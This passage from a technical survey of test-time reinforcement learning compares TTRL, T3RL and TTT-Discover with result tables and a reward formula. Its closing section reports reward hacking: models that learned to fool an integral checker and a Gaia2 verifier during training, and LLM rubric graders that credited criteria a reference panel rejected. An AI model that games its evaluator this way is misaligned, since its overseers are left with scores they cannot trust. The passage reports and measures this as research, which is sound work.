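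The check gave the right verdict on 73% to 75% of rollouts, and at most about 40% of the rollouts it confirmed were correct. Python runs a program as written, so a program that confirms a wrong answer must have computed something other than what the question asked. For example, on the restaurant bill, 4 × 20 × 1.2 runs without error and confirms 96.

A weaker verifier does more damage. When the verifier had only 0.5 billion parameters, T3RL scored lower than TTRL on all three benchmarks, including 32.0 against 34.6 on MATH-500. The verifier was instructed to recompute the answer, but it often copied the rollout's answer into a program that only printed it, which would confirm any answer.

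With the larger verifier, T3RL beat TTRL in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Each cell shows TTRL's score followed by T3RL's:

| Model | AIME 2024 | AMC | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.8 → 20.8 | 48.9 → 50.9 | 73.0 → 74.6 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 3.5 → 4.1 | 28.6 → 30.7 | 63.2 → 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 36.4 → 40.0 | 71.7 → 74.2 | 88.4 → 89.5 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 7.5 → 8.3 | 16.9 → 19.9 | 40.0 → 42.2 |
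| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 13.3 → 17.1 | 31.3 → 34.2 | 61.6 → 63.3 |

Even the largest gain, five points on AIME, is only one or two problems, and it relies on a TTRL score taken from Zuo and colleagues. Half of that gain came from having a second model judge the rollouts, which raised the score to 18.3 without running any code. Verification changed the winning answer on 12.9% of MATH-500 questions but only 5.4% of AIME questions, even though wrong majorities are much more common on harder questions.

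The method worked best on questions that are easy to translate into logical formulas for a solver to check. In one type of logic puzzle, each character either always tells the truth or always lies, so a model can turn the statements almost directly into formulas. TTRL lowered accuracy on these puzzles from 52.1% to 48.6%, while T3RL raised it to 78.5%.

### An evaluator for the problem itself

Some problems come with a program that can score any proposed solution. *Learning to Discover at Test Time* (Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues, 2026) uses such programs to train a model on one scientific or engineering problem at a time. For example, when the task is to write fast code for a graphics chip, faster code earns a higher reward, and code that fails the correctness checks earns 0. The method, TTT-Discover, trains OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b for 50 steps, with 512 attempts per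 step, at a cost of about $500.

The user needs only the best solution, so the update concentrates on the highest scores. The advantage of an attempt with score R is

$$A_i=\frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{\frac1G\sum_j e^{\beta R_j}}-1$$

before a penalty for moving away from the original model. For four attempts that score 0, 1, 2 and 3, subtracting the average gives −1.5, −0.5, +0.5 and +1.5. With β = 2, the formula instead gives −0.99, −0.94, −0.53 and +2.46, so only the best attempt becomes more likely. The method adjusts β during the run and starts many attempts from good earlier solutions.

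Yuksekgonul and colleagues removed parts of the method to see which ones mattered. They used a contest to write the fastest code for one matrix operation on Nvidia's H100 chip:

| Method | Best running time, in microseconds |
|---|---|
| Best human entry | 1,371 |
| TTT-Discover | 1,203 |
| Training on the average reward, with reuse of earlier solutions | 1,986 |
| Reuse of earlier solutions, no training | 2,061 |
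| TTT-Discover's training, no reuse | 5,274 |
| Neither training nor reuse | 5,352 |

Reusing earlier solutions made the largest difference. Training on the average reward added little, but training that favoured the best attempts cut the time by about 40%.

TTT-Discover also set records on two mathematical problems in January 2026. On one, posed by Paul Erdős in 1955, it lowered the best known upper bound from 0.380924 to 0.380876. On a third problem, it fell just short of the existing record. Anyone can check these bounds by evaluating the functions the model found.

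Agreement among attempts can't lock in a wrong answer here, because the evaluator scores each attempt separately and 512 copies of a poor solution all get a poor score. The Lean checker protects AlphaProof in the same way, but the self-graded Countdown runs had no such protection.

With a good evaluator, changing the weights may not be the best use of computation. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Can Test-Time Memory Evolution Outperform Test-Time Training for Scientific Discovery?*, replaced TTT-Discover's weight updates with a memory that changes during the run. With Qwen3-8B, this gave better results on all five mathematical tasks and used 83% to 85% less computation. *Evolving in Thought Space* (2026) trains only a small model that suggests high-level changes, which avoids the computation needed to update the much larger model that writes the solutions.

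TTT-Discover also needs a score that distinguishes slightly better attempts from slightly worse ones. *Test-Time Self-Distillation* (Hübotter, Lübeck and colleagues) addresses tasks where an attempt only passes or fails, so there are no partial successes to build on.

### What an evaluator leaves out

An evaluator can be accurate and still measure something other than what the user wants. In a second contest, for fast code on an AMD chip, Yuksekgonul and colleagues timed the attempts on Nvidia chips during training because they couldn't get enough AMD ones. On the AMD chip, the resulting code was not significantly faster than the best human entry. The difference in chips may not be the only cause, since the code for the first contest ran fast on AMD chips too. The organisers also noted that the winning code from the first contest stores numbers at reduced precision, which the rules allowed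 but which could make calculations unstable in full-scale use.

A model can also learn to fool an evaluator during training, as one did with Simonds and Yoshiyama's integral checker. *Gaia2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, describes an agent that learned to exploit the first version of an automatic verifier during reinforcement learning. An extra check stopped the exploit.

The risk is greater when a language model does the grading. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) measures this on medical and science questions by comparing the verdicts of graders, which check each response against a list of criteria, with the majority vote of a reference panel. Before training, the stronger of two graders agreed with the panel on 92% of verdicts. But of the criteria for which responses newly gained credit during training, the panel rejected 15% to 21% on medical questions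 and 19% to 28% on science questions. These shares did not trend upward as training continued.
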